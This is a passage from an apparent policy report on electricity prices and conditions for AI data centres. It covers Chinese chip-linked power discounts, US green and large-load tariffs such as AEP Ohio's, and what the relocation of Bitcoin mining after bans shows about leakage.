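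Little seems to have been confirmed since. Reuters repeated the Financial Times story, which relied on unnamed sources, in *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips*, but could not immediately confirm it. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) explains why such a policy would make sense for a country with plenty of power and a shortage of advanced chips, but its only source for the subsidies is the Financial Times. The Strategist treats the discounts as fact and as a sign of weak demand for computing in western China. No province appears to have published its terms, a list of recipients or the amount it has paid. The story is plausible because it fits the ban on foreign chips and the provinces' long history of competing for data centres, but it still rests on one newspaper's account.

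### Checking which chips a site uses

If the account is right, the provinces' discount for domestic chips is the closest any government has come to setting a power price according to what runs inside a data centre. It depends only on who made the chips, so a company could train any model for any customer and still qualify. Britain's discount depends on the data centre's location, France's on how the operator manages energy, and Beijing's surcharge on how much electricity goes to cooling and other overheads.

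Nobody has described how the provinces check the condition, whether by counting chips or by accepting the operator's word, or how they treat a site with both Chinese and foreign chips. They might refuse such a site the discount, or give it only to a separately metered hall. A Chinese chip is also hard to define, since a processor designed in Shenzhen may contain foreign memory or come from a foreign factory.

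The rules for checking PUE are much clearer. The industry ministry's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a manual for inspectors, specifies which energy uses to count and how to calculate the measured PUE. The operator first checks its own site, and officials then review the result. In 2026 Shanghai's economy commission included computing facilities with more than 800 racks in its yearly energy inspections. The provinces could add a chip count to such inspections, but there is no sign that they have.

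The chip condition also works against the energy-saving policies, and the conflict doesn't show up in PUE. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh for computing and 20 GWh for overheads, a PUE of 1.2. It switches to chips that qualify it for half-price power but need 40% more electricity for the same work, and its overheads grow in proportion. Computing now takes 140 GWh and overheads 28 GWh, so the site uses 48 GWh more, but its PUE is still 1.2 and it still passes any efficiency test based on PUE.

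Beijing's digital plan includes a measure that would show this, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that AI models read and write) per kWh. The plan aims to raise it from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. The target is not binding, and a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model, but the measure at least relates electricity use to output.

### The May 2026 plan for AI and energy

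On 9 May 2026 the central government published an action plan for AI and energy that would go further in using prices to influence when and where data centres run. Most data centres run at a steady rate whatever power costs. Under the plan, those that move work to hours or regions with plenty of wind and solar power are to get cheaper and greener electricity, while those that require a constant supply are to pay for it. The plan also encourages new sites to sign multi-year contracts with renewable generators. The government will also test AI centres of a gigawatt or more with dedicated power supplies.

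Chinapolicy collects the views of engineers and operators, and most doubt that prices will change much. Yue Hao says that trials of flexible computing remain experiments because the income seldom covers the risk to the computing. A voltage dip of a few milliseconds can corrupt a model in training, and Yue cites an estimate by Amazon that a minute's interruption costs $5 million. For comparison, suppose a 100 MW site shifts 30 MW of its load for four hours every day, and power is 0.50 yuan per kWh cheaper at the other time:

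30,000 kW × 4 hours × 365 days × 0.50 yuan = 22 million yuan, or $3.2 million a year

Amazon's figure presumably refers to a much bigger operation. But even if an interruption at this site cost a tenth as much, seven minutes of it would wipe out the year's gain.

The prices are not ready either. Wang Chunhui, a professor who advises the industry ministry, points out that operators must first pay for batteries and new connections, while local governments have yet to write clear rules on what flexible sites will earn. Power sent over a direct line from a wind or solar farm to a data centre, an arrangement the national energy plan of June 2026 also supports, still costs more per kilowatt-hour than subsidised grid power. Subsidies like those western provinces use to attract data centres can therefore work against the central government's plan.

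According to Liu Zhi, a researcher at Tsinghua University, the staff who buy electricity within the companies have no authority to move computing work, and those who run the computers see no reason to risk a failure for a saving that is very small compared with the company's revenue.

A low electricity price can still influence where a company builds a data centre. Alibaba's Wang Chaoyang estimates that a cheap region can save a 1 GW data centre 5 billion yuan a year, though he says latency and carbon intensity matter too. A company chooses a site once, and the person deciding is senior enough to weigh the power bill against everything else. The saving then arrives every year without any change to how the computers run. Flexible operation requires engineers to take a small risk every day, and they would answer for any failure while another department kept the savings.

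## Green tariffs and large-load tariffs offered by utilities

In the United States, utilities set many of the conditions on a data centre's electricity through tariffs approved by state regulators. A green tariff lets a large customer pay for power from specified clean generators. A large-load tariff requires a very large customer to pay for its grid capacity for years, even if it does not use that capacity. Neither usually makes electricity cheaper. Operators choose green tariffs because they want clean power, and accept large-load tariffs because they need a grid connection.

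### Three kinds of green tariff

In many states, a company must buy its electricity from the local utility, not directly from a wind or solar farm. Green tariffs let it buy renewable power through the utility, and they come in three common forms.

In a pass-through contract, the utility buys a generator's output for many years and resells it to one customer at cost plus a fee. In a subscription, the utility contracts for one large project and sells shares of its output to several customers, often for shorter periods. The utility risks being left with unsold shares if subscribers leave.

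Under a market-based rate, the customer pays the hourly wholesale price instead of the utility's fixed energy rate, and signs a separate financial contract with a generator that sells into the same market. Suppose a data centre has guaranteed a wind farm $40 per MWh. When the wholesale price is $60, the data centre pays $60 for its power and the wind farm pays it $20. When the price is $30, the data centre pays $30 for its power and pays the wind farm $10. Its net cost is $40 per MWh in both cases, as long as the wind farm is producing as much as the data centre uses.

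### Geothermal power in Nevada

Nevada's Clean Transition Tariff is a pass-through contract for clean plants that can run day and night. Google and NV Energy, the state's main utility, announced it in 2024. Its first project is a 115 MW geothermal plant by Fervo Energy, which drills into hot rock and circulates water through it to make steam.

Google pays NV Energy for the geothermal power, and NV Energy pays Fervo under a long-term contract. Google also pays for its use of the grid and for any ordinary power it needs when the plant produces too little. The contract gives Fervo a predictable income, which makes it easier to borrow for construction. The arrangement is meant to make Google, rather than NV Energy's other customers, pay any extra cost of the geothermal plant.

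For illustration, suppose the geothermal power costs $90 per MWh, NV Energy would otherwise have spent $60, and the plant runs at 90% of capacity:

115 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = 907,000 MWh a year  
907,000 MWh × ($90 − $60) = $27 million a year

An AI data centre of about this size costs some $850 million a year at Epoch AI's rate, so the premium would add 3% to its costs, as much as the largest British discount would remove. A company that has promised its investors clean power may well pay the premium, but a company without such a promise has no financial reason to.

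The $60 is also an estimate, because nobody can observe what the utility would have spent. If the regulator allowed $70 when the true figure was $60, other customers would pay $9 million a year towards Google's clean power.

### Whether the tariff builds anything

American companies and cities have contracted several gigawatts of clean capacity, mostly wind and solar, through green tariffs. This total does not show how much of the capacity is additional, since a utility might have built the same solar farm anyway to meet a state target or because it was the cheapest option. Subscriptions to an existing project add no capacity directly, although strong demand may persuade the utility to build another.

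The case for additionality is stronger in Nevada, because Fervo's method is new and expensive, and lenders are reluctant to finance a plant without a guaranteed buyer. But even an additional plant can replace other clean power. If NV Energy cancelled a planned solar farm because it now had geothermal power, the net gain would be smaller than 115 MW.

Google has a different arrangement in Indiana, where its Fort Wayne data centre began taking power in November 2024. According to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026), the utility I&M sought approval for a contract for Google to transfer long-term clean generating capacity to I&M and take part in a demand-response scheme designed for the data centre. I&M can use the capacity to show that it has enough power for peak demand. The arrangement is additional only if Google's earlier contracts caused someone to build that capacity.

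### Annual and hourly matching

Even an additional plant may not produce power when the data centre needs it. Most corporate claims to run on 100% renewable energy are based on annual matching, in which the company buys as much clean energy over a year as it consumes. Hourly matching requires clean supply to cover consumption in every hour.

A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. If its operator contracts for a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours each day, the farm also generates 2,400 MWh a day. During those eight hours, the data centre uses 800 MWh of the solar power and the other 1,600 MWh goes to the grid. In the remaining 16 hours, the data centre takes 1,600 MWh from the grid.

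| Contracted clean supply | Annual match | Hourly match | Other power needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW of solar for 8 hours | 100% | 33% | 1,600 MWh |
| The same, with a battery that stores 800 MWh | 100% | 67% | 800 MWh |
| 100 MW of geothermal, day and night | 100% | 100% | None |

The effect on emissions depends on which power stations change their output. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid recommend using marginal emissions, the change in a grid's emissions when demand rises slightly, instead of average emissions. They put gas power at 885 pounds of CO₂-equivalent per MWh over a 100-year horizon and coal at 2,089. If gas plants supply the data centre at night, they emit 642 tonnes a day. If the surplus solar power at midday lets gas plants cut their output by the same amount, it avoids 642 tonnes, and annual matching is right to count the data centre's net emissions as zero.

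Annual matching gives the wrong result if the grid already has more solar power at midday than it can use. The data centre's surplus then only makes another solar farm switch off, and the 642 tonnes of emissions remain. If coal plants supply the data centre at night and its surplus displaces gas, emissions rise by a net 874 tonnes. Annual matching therefore becomes less reliable as a region builds more solar.

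A government that makes clean power a condition of a discount has to choose between annual and hourly matching. Certificates for annual matching are cheap and easy to check. Hourly matching costs more, but it would push operators to use batteries, geothermal or nuclear power, or to move some of their computing to sunny hours. Australia's energy ministers have left this choice open, while Chinese operators can meet their renewable-power requirement with certificates.

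### The theory in "Certificates without Electrons?"

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, developed a theory of this mismatch and then looked for its effects on American power plants. They call the unmatched consumption the timing wedge:

Timing wedge = average shortfall of clean supply below load, counting surplus hours as zero

It follows that:

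Timing wedge = (total load − total clean supply) + total surplus

Annual matching makes the bracket zero, so the shortage equals the surplus. In the solar example, both are 1,600 MWh a day. Buying more solar certificates would increase the surplus without reducing the shortage at night.

The theory compares three ways of buying clean power. The first is unbundled certificates, which a company buys separately from its electricity, often from existing wind or solar farms. The second is a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a new plant's output. The third is a clean plant with storage on the data centre's own site. Golden and colleagues conclude that certificates leave the largest wedge and that on-site power with enough storage leaves almost none.

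They rank the three in the same order for how many new plants each brings about. Investors want a higher return when income is uncertain:

Required return = basic return + price of risk × variability of income

Suppose investors want a 7% return from a plant with a secure income and 10% from one that sells at volatile market prices. A $100 million plant must then earn $7 million a year in the first case and $10 million in the second. Each new plant lowers the income of the others, so developers stop building sooner when they need the higher return. A power purchase agreement fixes the price but leaves the developer with the risk of a calm or cloudy year. In the model, an on-site contract removes that risk too.

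Much of the ranking follows from Golden and colleagues' assumptions. They assume that certificate money goes to existing plants, so certificates produce almost no new ones. They also assume that on-site plants have the safest income, but a plant that serves one building loses its only customer if the operator closes that building.

The theory also overstates the climate harm from the mismatch. It counts emissions from the hours of shortage without subtracting those avoided by the surplus, even though a tonne of CO₂ avoided at midday cancels a tonne emitted at night. The wedge is a better measure of strain on the local grid, because power exported at midday does not help a grid that is short of power in the evening.

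### From AI models to gas plants

No public data show when or in which building a company trains a model, so Golden and colleagues started with the release date of a well-known AI model, identified the company behind it, and used a commercial database to find the AI data centres that the company runs or rents. They then took every fossil-fuel generator within 20 miles of those sites, using the hourly output that generators report to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

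The study treats the two months before a release as training and the two months after as customer use. It uses difference-in-differences, the method Tian and colleagues also used to study tax exemptions. Each of the 19 releases is a separate experiment, with generators that have no AI data centre nearby as the comparison group. The data cover 2021 to 2023 and include 35.6 million hourly readings, about 900,000 of them from generators near the data centres. The analysis adjusts for weather, gas prices and each generator's efficiency.

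The nearby generators each produced 6.33 MWh more per hour two months before release, and 5.20 MWh more two months after, than in the month before release. The average generator in the data produces 218 MWh an hour, so these are increases of 2–3%. Golden and colleagues calculate that the extra output after some releases exceeded 500 GWh, about as much as 47,000 American households use in a year.

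They also report worse power quality in the service areas of utilities that supply AI data centres, equivalent to an extra half to one outage a year for the average customer. Power quality improved in areas where the data centres had on-site generation.

### Why the estimates are doubtful

The total of 500 GWh is hard to believe. Spread over two months, it equals a constant 340 MW. By Newkirk and colleagues' figures, that would power about 260,000 H100 chips, probably far more than any company devoted to a single model in those years. The generators may have been responding to other growth in demand nearby, such as from ordinary cloud computing or new homes.

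The study's dates are also unreliable. For GPT-3, it uses the day in November 2021 when OpenAI removed the waiting list for its paid service. OpenAI had published the model in May 2020, so none of the model's original training took place in the two months before the study's date. Google's PaLM is the only example in the appendix with both a confirmed training location and a verified date. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that companies may train models at sites missing from the database, and that the study may have attributed activity to buildings that had no part in it.

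The higher output two months before release could reflect training, as the study assumes. It could also mean that the two groups of generators were already on different trends, which would undermine the comparison. A formal test finds no difference in trends (p = 0.32), but this is hard to reconcile with the highly significant estimate for the same period.

The checks meant to support the result also cast doubt on it. The estimated effect is 74 MWh per hour when the sample includes only confirmed training locations, and 63 MWh per hour when it includes only verified dates. Both figures are at least ten times the main estimates, although Golden and colleagues say the effect weakens in these stricter samples, as expected.

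The most quoted result, a 25% rise in wholesale prices around Chicago, conflicts with the study's own formula:

Percentage rise in price = percentage rise in demand ÷ supply elasticity

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which generators increase output when the price rises by 1%. The study gives a value of 31.64 for the Chicago zone. At that elasticity, a 25% price rise would require demand to rise by about 800%. Demand did not rise that much, so either the elasticity or the price effect must be wrong.

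The data do not include how any data centre bought its clean power, so they cannot show whether certificates work worse than long-term contracts. The closest comparison is between sites with and without on-site generation, but only 87 facilities have it. The theory is about renewable plants with batteries, whereas on-site generation at American data centres is often gas or diesel. Golden and colleagues say that a direct test of which contracts lead to new plants is the natural next step. The study's arithmetic on annual matching is sound, but its estimates should carry little weight in deciding how strict a clean-power condition should be.

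### AEP Ohio's terms

A clean-power contract does not guarantee that the data centre will open. AEP Ohio, a utility that delivers electricity in much of the state, faced this problem on a large scale. In March 2023, it stopped signing up new data centres to study how an expected 30,000 MW of extra demand would affect its grid. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered the utility to introduce a special tariff and lift the moratorium.

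PUCO (2025) adopted a settlement backed by AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others over one backed by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a manufacturers' group. The rejected settlement would have treated data centres like other heavy electricity users. News From The States reports that it would have started at 50 MW and offered lower minimum payments, a more gradual build-up and an easier exit.

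Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff* describes the adopted terms, which apply to new data-centre loads above 25 MW:

| Term | What the data centre must do |
|---|---|
| Minimum payment | Pay demand charges on up to 85% of its contracted capacity, compared with 65% before |
| Length | Sign for at least eight years after a build-up period of up to four years |
| Exit fee | Pay three years of minimum charges, and stay at least five years after the build-up |
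| Site | Name a specific site and own it or hold exclusive rights to it |
| Cancellation | Repay all construction costs if it cancels or delays by more than a year |

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* also requires a customer to provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of its total minimum charges over the contract, unless the customer has a high credit rating and cash of more than ten times the collateral.

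The 85% applies to demand charges, which pay for the grid. Ohio customers can choose their own energy supplier, so the tariff doesn't oblige a data centre to buy electricity it cannot use.

To see what the terms cost, assume a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt a month and a contract for 100 MW:

85,000 kW × $10 × 12 months = $10.2 million a year

A site that drew only 60 MW would otherwise pay $7.2 million a year, so the minimum charge adds $3 million a year. If the minimum averages half its full level during a four-year build-up, the charges total $102 million over 12 years and the collateral is $51 million.

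Leaving early can save money only for an operator that signed for longer than the minimum term. An operator with the shortest permitted contract can leave no earlier than five years after the build-up, when three years of minimum charges remain, and the exit fee is also three years of charges.

These sums are small for an AI company that is ready to build. At Epoch AI's rate, a data centre with a 100 MW connection costs about $750 million a year, so the minimum charges for all 12 years equal about seven weeks of its costs. A developer with an option on some farmland and no customers would struggle to provide $51 million. The tariff can therefore remove speculative projects without much burden on serious ones.

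A minimum demand charge weakens the incentive to save electricity. An operator that reduces its peak from 85 MW to 75 MW still pays demand charges on 85 MW, so it saves only on energy charges. Similarly, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on electricity use encourages companies to use less, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand.

### From 30,000 MW to 5,642 MW

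AEP Ohio reported in February 2026 that the tariff had cut its queue by more than 80%. The figures in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* confirm the fall and show where it happened:

| Stage | Load | Share of the original | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | Over 30,000 MW | 100% | Express interest |
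| Requests for a formal study | 13,023 MW | 43% | Secure a site and pay a study fee |
| Signed contracts | 5,642 MW | 19% | Accept the minimum charges and other terms |

The signed contracts add to the 12,219 MW that AEP Ohio had agreed before the tariff, bringing the total to 17,861 MW. Peak demand from all its customers has been 8,000–10,500 MW in recent years, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Even after the fall, the utility expects data centres to add far more load than it now serves.

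Whether the fall was an achievement depends on what the 30,000 MW represented. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, says the number was a figure for the media that AEP never used as a planning forecast. If so, the tariff removed projects that nobody was going to build power lines for. But AEP Ohio had halted new connections for over two years because of this expected demand, so the figure affected customers even if AEP never used it in a forecast.

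The association also accuses AEP of still overstating demand to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Ohio. PJM buys generating capacity in advance, so inflated forecasts can raise everyone's bills. The association says the 13,000 MW figure was at least 3,300 MW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. AEP Ohio says it will now use the load from signed contracts for transmission planning, which should remove part of that excess.

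### Speculative, or gone to Texas?

Applicants for about 17,000 MW dropped out before the formal studies. The $10,000–100,000 fee can hardly have deterred a company with money and a site. Developers often request power for the same project from several utilities and keep the best offer, and these duplicate requests cost little until a utility asks for land and a fee. In *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026), AEP Ohio's Zach Miller calls the speculative applicants "tire kickers". That description probably fits most of those who left at this stage, though some serious developers may have left because they already knew what the contract would require.

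The next 7,400 MW is harder to explain. These customers had sites and had paid for studies, but did not sign for this capacity after seeing AEP Ohio's plans and charges. They may have failed to find tenants or lenders, disliked the connection date, or signed for less than they first requested. Some may have built elsewhere. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the tariff creates this risk.

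Some of the projects that withdrew in Ohio may have moved to Texas. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026) reports that contracted load at AEP's Texas business rose from 13 GW to about 36 GW between autumn 2025 and February 2026, just as Ohio customers were deciding whether to sign. The timing fits a move, but the increase was about three times the 7.4 GW that dropped out in Ohio at this stage, so most of it must have had other causes. Nobody seems to have traced individual projects from one state to the other. Comparing a list of the companies that withdrew with later contracts in other states would settle much of the question.

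A later contract suggests that the tariff has not deterred the largest developers. AEP's contracted large loads across all its states reached 84 GW in October 2026, mainly because of SB Energy's 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). If the earlier Ohio contracts all stand, AEP Ohio now has about 28 GW under contract, almost as much as the interest it once thought inflated. However, the SB Energy project includes about 10.2 GW of new gas-fired generation (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*), so it depends less on spare power from the grid than most data centres do.

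### Clean-power and flexibility conditions

The Ohio project also shows how little commitment has to do with clean power. AEP Ohio's main terms concern payment, and a data centre that runs entirely on gas can meet them. Other arrangements ask for different things:

| Arrangement | Clean-power condition | Flexibility condition |
|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio's tariff | None in its main terms | On-site generation can reduce the contracted capacity if the site can cut its load instantly |
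| Nevada's Clean Transition Tariff | Power from specified clean plants | None needed, since the plant runs day and night |
| I&M's contract with Google | Google transfers clean capacity to the utility | Google reduces demand when the grid is under strain |
| PJM's proposal of 2026 | New supply, apparently of any kind | Customers without new supply may lose power first |

Both arrangements with clean-power conditions involve Google, which has its own clean-energy goals. The conditions therefore reflect what a willing buyer wanted, and are not evidence that a utility could impose the same terms on an operator that cares only about cost and speed.

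Tariffs like Ohio's have spread quickly. Utility Dive reports that regulators have approved large-load tariffs for AEP's utilities in Ohio, Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia, and that proposals are pending in Michigan, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. By September 2025, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana and Wyoming had also allowed utilities to treat data centres as a separate customer class, according to EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2025). As more states adopt similar terms, operators have less to gain by moving to avoid them, and a state that adds a clean-power condition differs more noticeably from the others.

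PJM's proposal would use access to power as the incentive by making new large customers bring their own new supply or risk being the first to lose power when the grid is short. PUCO (2026) asked federal regulators to apply this only to data centres and cryptocurrency miners, so that factories keep their existing protection. The threat is serious for an operator whose chips earn far more than their electricity costs, but the operator could remove it as effectively by building gas turbines as by building solar panels and batteries.

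Large technology companies made the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge to the White House in 2026, agreeing to pay for the power and grid equipment that their data centres need. A pledge does not impose metering, collateral or exit fees, so a company that breaks it loses only goodwill unless a regulator writes the commitment into a tariff.

Ohio has done so for the cost of supplying energy to data centres that leave their own supplier and return to the utility's default service. In August 2026, citing the pledge, PUCO (2026) required these data centres to give 180 days' notice, and required AEP Ohio to buy their energy separately and charge them the full cost. Without this rule, a sudden return by a very large customer could have raised the default price for households.

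Abu Dhabi is planning a tariff specifically for data centres. The emirate's government controls its power companies, so it could set the price and conditions without the rival settlements and court challenges that a regulator faces in Ohio. It could also offer a real discount, which American utilities can seldom do without making other customers pay for it.

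## Leakage: what the relocation of Bitcoin mining shows

Nobody has traced the data-centre projects that left AEP Ohio's queue, so it is unclear how many moved to another state. The relocation of Bitcoin mining is much better documented. Miners use specialised computers to compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new bitcoins. China banned mining in 2021, and researchers have since tracked the machines using customs records, network data and electricity statistics.

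The way Bitcoin pays miners makes leakage likely. The network issues the same number of coins however many machines compete, so when one country shuts its miners down, miners elsewhere earn more coins. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains that the higher earnings attract machines to other countries until total computing power returns to its previous level, unless the ban permanently lowers the price of Bitcoin.

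### Where the machines went

In September 2019 China had 75.5% of the world's Bitcoin computing power. Its share was already falling sharply before the 2021 ban, according to Rauchs (2021) of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council promised a crackdown, and within a month the four main mining provinces had ordered miners to stop. The network lost 38% of its computing power in June but had recovered almost all of it by the end of the year.

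| Share of global mining | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 38% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The first two columns come from Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) and the last from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Computing power in the United States had already risen by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, so the ban did not cause all of the growth there.

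Customs data give firmer evidence that machines moved. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) found that after the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to countries with a mining industry rose by 30% relative to exports of similar electronics, mainly because more went to the United States. There, it went mostly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

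They then compared electricity use in mining and non-mining areas of both countries, before and after the ban:

Four Chinese provinces: 4 × 1,692 = 6,768 GWh a month less  
Five American states: 5 × 419 = 2,095 GWh a month more  
Leakage: 2,095 ÷ 6,768 = 31%

For electricity from fossil fuels, the figure is 37%, and in the United States much of the extra output came from old coal plants. The true leakage is probably higher, because the calculation excludes Kazakhstan and every other destination. The estimate also depends on the method. When George and colleagues analysed each country separately, they found a smaller fall in China and almost the same rise in the United States, which would put leakage at 44%.

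Researchers disagree about whether the ban helped the climate. Fortune (2022) reports that the share of renewables in Bitcoin's power fell from 42% to 25% as miners left the hydropower of Sichuan and Yunnan. De Vries and colleagues estimate that the network's emissions rose by about 17%, but George and colleagues find that fossil generation fell by more in China than it rose in the United States.

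The estimates differ largely in how they treat hydropower. An estimate based on the power mix around each mine treats a miner in Yunnan as clean. But when Yunnan's miners stopped, the province's fossil generation fell by about 900 GWh a month, presumably because other customers could now use the hydropower. Two very large dams that opened nearby in June 2021 could also have reduced fossil generation, but George and colleagues adjusted for them. They also found a fall in coal-heavy Inner Mongolia, which got no new dam. Their measure is the better guide to global emissions, although it too omits Kazakhstan, where most electricity comes from coal.

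### The miners who stayed

China's reported share went from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge data come from mining pools, groups of miners who share their income, and the pools locate members by internet address. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many Chinese miners never stopped mining, but disguised their location with foreign proxy servers until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Some of the exodus in the August figures was therefore false, and Germany and Ireland appeared to have sizeable mining industries despite little or no other evidence of them.

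Sichuan was the only one of the four provinces where George and colleagues found no fall in electricity use. Its many small dams may have let miners take power without using the public grid. By October 2025 China was back in third place with 14% of global mining, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). The report links the recovery to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces. Some of the capacity that officials wanted for AI and cloud computing may now be serving miners.

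### Kazakhstan's grid

Trucks carried mining machines from China into Kazakhstan, where one mining company got dozens of calls a day from Chinese owners looking for space. Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, reports that national electricity use rose by 8% in 2021, compared with 1–2% in a normal year. Most of the power stations are in the north and the lines to the south are weak, but many smaller mines opened in the south. On 25 January 2022 the south lost power for about twelve hours, along with Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. Ageing power stations and lines were also to blame. A lower electricity price in the north might have kept some of the machines off the weakest part of the grid.

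Kazakhstan's government raised taxes on miners and began closing mines. By mid-March 2022 it had announced the closure of 106 mines, 51 of them illegal. A law that took effect in April 2023 requires licences for both the site and its machines, and miners must send at least 55% of their coins through services in Astana's financial centre, where the state can trace and tax them. Miners also have to buy electricity from abroad, which in practice means Russia.

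Two of Estecahandy's cases are relevant to conditional discounts. In one, a mine in a special economic zone paid a preferential electricity rate while officially making clothes. Its managers had allegedly bribed employees of the grid company and the electricity supplier with up to $3,000. In the other, a woman declared her several small mines and took steps to pay the special rate for miners. Police then came to close them, and one officer told her they had found her because she had declared the mines. Other mines she knew of, which had not been declared, kept running.

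### When a ban raises global emissions

Ibañez and colleagues modelled what would happen if other places banned mining. They mapped the world's miners, estimated the network's consumption at 148 TWh a year, and assigned each location the carbon intensity of its grid, or of its own generators if it was off-grid. For each ban, they set mining in the banning country to zero and divided the displaced machines among all other countries in proportion to their existing shares.

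The result depends on the leakage rate, the extra emissions abroad for each tonne avoided at home:

Leakage rate = share of activity that moves × (carbon intensity elsewhere ÷ carbon intensity at home)

Above one, the ban raises global emissions. Suppose a country bans mining that uses 10 TWh a year, and the rest of the network emits 300 grams of CO₂ per kWh, about the average in the study:

| | Clean grid, 100 g per kWh | Dirty grid, 700 g per kWh |
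|---|---|---|
| Emissions avoided at home | 1 million tonnes | 7 million tonnes |
| New emissions elsewhere if all mining moves | 3 million tonnes | 3 million tonnes |
| Leakage rate if all mining moves | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| Leakage rate if 31% moves | 0.93 | 0.13 |

In the model, a mining ban in Canada adds 2.5 million tonnes of emissions a year, one in Paraguay adds 1.9 million and one across the European Union adds 0.5 million. A ban in Kazakhstan cuts emissions by 3.4 million tonnes and one in Malaysia by about 1 million. National figures can hide opposite effects within a country, since a ban in Kentucky would cut emissions by 2.65 million tonnes but one in New York would add 1.5 million.

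These results assume that all the mining moves. If only 31% of the electricity use reappeared elsewhere, as George and colleagues estimate for the United States, even the clean country in the example would cut global emissions slightly. The model also uses average carbon intensity, which seems to have given the wrong result for Yunnan. If Canada banned mining and sold the spare hydropower to American states that burn gas, emissions might fall. Sang and colleagues, in an earlier study of the Chinese ban, predicted that emissions would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out proportionally and rise by 4.4% if they went where moving was most profitable.

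### A special price in Washington State

Miners' seasonal moves within China are evidence of how they respond to electricity prices. Sichuan and Yunnan had 63% of Chinese mining in the wet summer months, when hydropower was cheap, and only 30% in the dry winter. China's ban cannot show this response because it was far harsher than any tariff.

Some American utilities have set special prices for miners. In Washington State, staff at the public utility district of Chelan County designed a rate to recover the full expected cost of serving them, as Chelan PUD's *Cryptocurrency Staff Report* sets out. The district later mixed the market price into the energy charge, according to KPQ's *Chelan PUD Changes Rates For Bitcoin Miners and Data Centers*. The new charge of 6.03 cents per kWh implies that a third of the power is priced at market rates:

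(⅔ × 3.04 cents) + (⅓ × 12 cents) = 6.03 cents

The district also decided to move data centres to this rate. The 3-cent increase is almost exactly the size of the largest British discount, but it affects miners much more than data centres. Electricity is about half of a miner's costs, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 50%, or somewhat less if demand charges stay the same. For Epoch AI's data centre, where electricity is 7% of the total, it would add 7%.

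Grant County, also in central Washington, voted to roughly triple its rates over three years for technology businesses it considered unproven and risky. *Cryptocurrency miners go to federal court to block 'crippling' electric rate hike* (Banse, 2019) reports that the miners asked a federal judge to stop the increase, saying it would cripple them. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the size of the increase makes the claim believable. Neither district seems to have published an estimate of how much mining its rates drove away.

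Evidence that miners respond to carbon prices is weaker. *Does Carbon Pricing Displace Crypto-Mining Emissions?* (2026) finds that when Bitcoin and European carbon allowances rose together, emissions from Russian power stations tended to grow slightly faster, at least on days when their growth was otherwise low. The paper interprets this as mining moving to Russia. But it compares daily changes, and moving mining equipment to another country takes longer than a day.

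### How far this applies to AI data centres

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly costs other than electricity, per MW | About $0.7 million | About $7.9 million |
| Time to set up elsewhere | Often weeks, using containers | 12–24 months in the United States |
| Network | An ordinary internet connection | High-capacity fibre, sometimes with little delay |
| Data and customers | None | Contracts and laws can tie data to a country |
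| Moving the hardware | Trucks carried it into Kazakhstan | Advanced chips may need an American export licence |

The mining figure in the first row assumes that electricity is half of all costs and that the miner pays Epoch's US electricity price. Many miners pay less, so the real gap is probably wider.

Because of this difference in cost, an AI operator would need a discount for much longer than a miner to recover the expense of moving. Sang and colleagues put the longest relocation at 55 days. In that time, a miner whose income just covers its costs would lose about $220,000 per megawatt, which the Scottish discount would repay in ten months. An AI operator that could have rented out every chip at $2.40 an hour would lose $2.4 million per megawatt, or almost nine years of the discount, and would also need a new building. Existing AI data centres will therefore hardly ever move because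 of electricity prices.

New AI sites are much freer to go elsewhere, and so is the computing itself. George and colleagues point out that cloud companies can send work to another of their facilities without moving any equipment. The amount of computing done abroad can be large. French digital services already use more than half of their electricity abroad, and the French environment agency expects that share to reach two-thirds. This share doesn't measure leakage, because French rules may not have caused it. But a surcharge on French data centres could increase it even if none of them closed, because French companies can rent servers in another country within hours.

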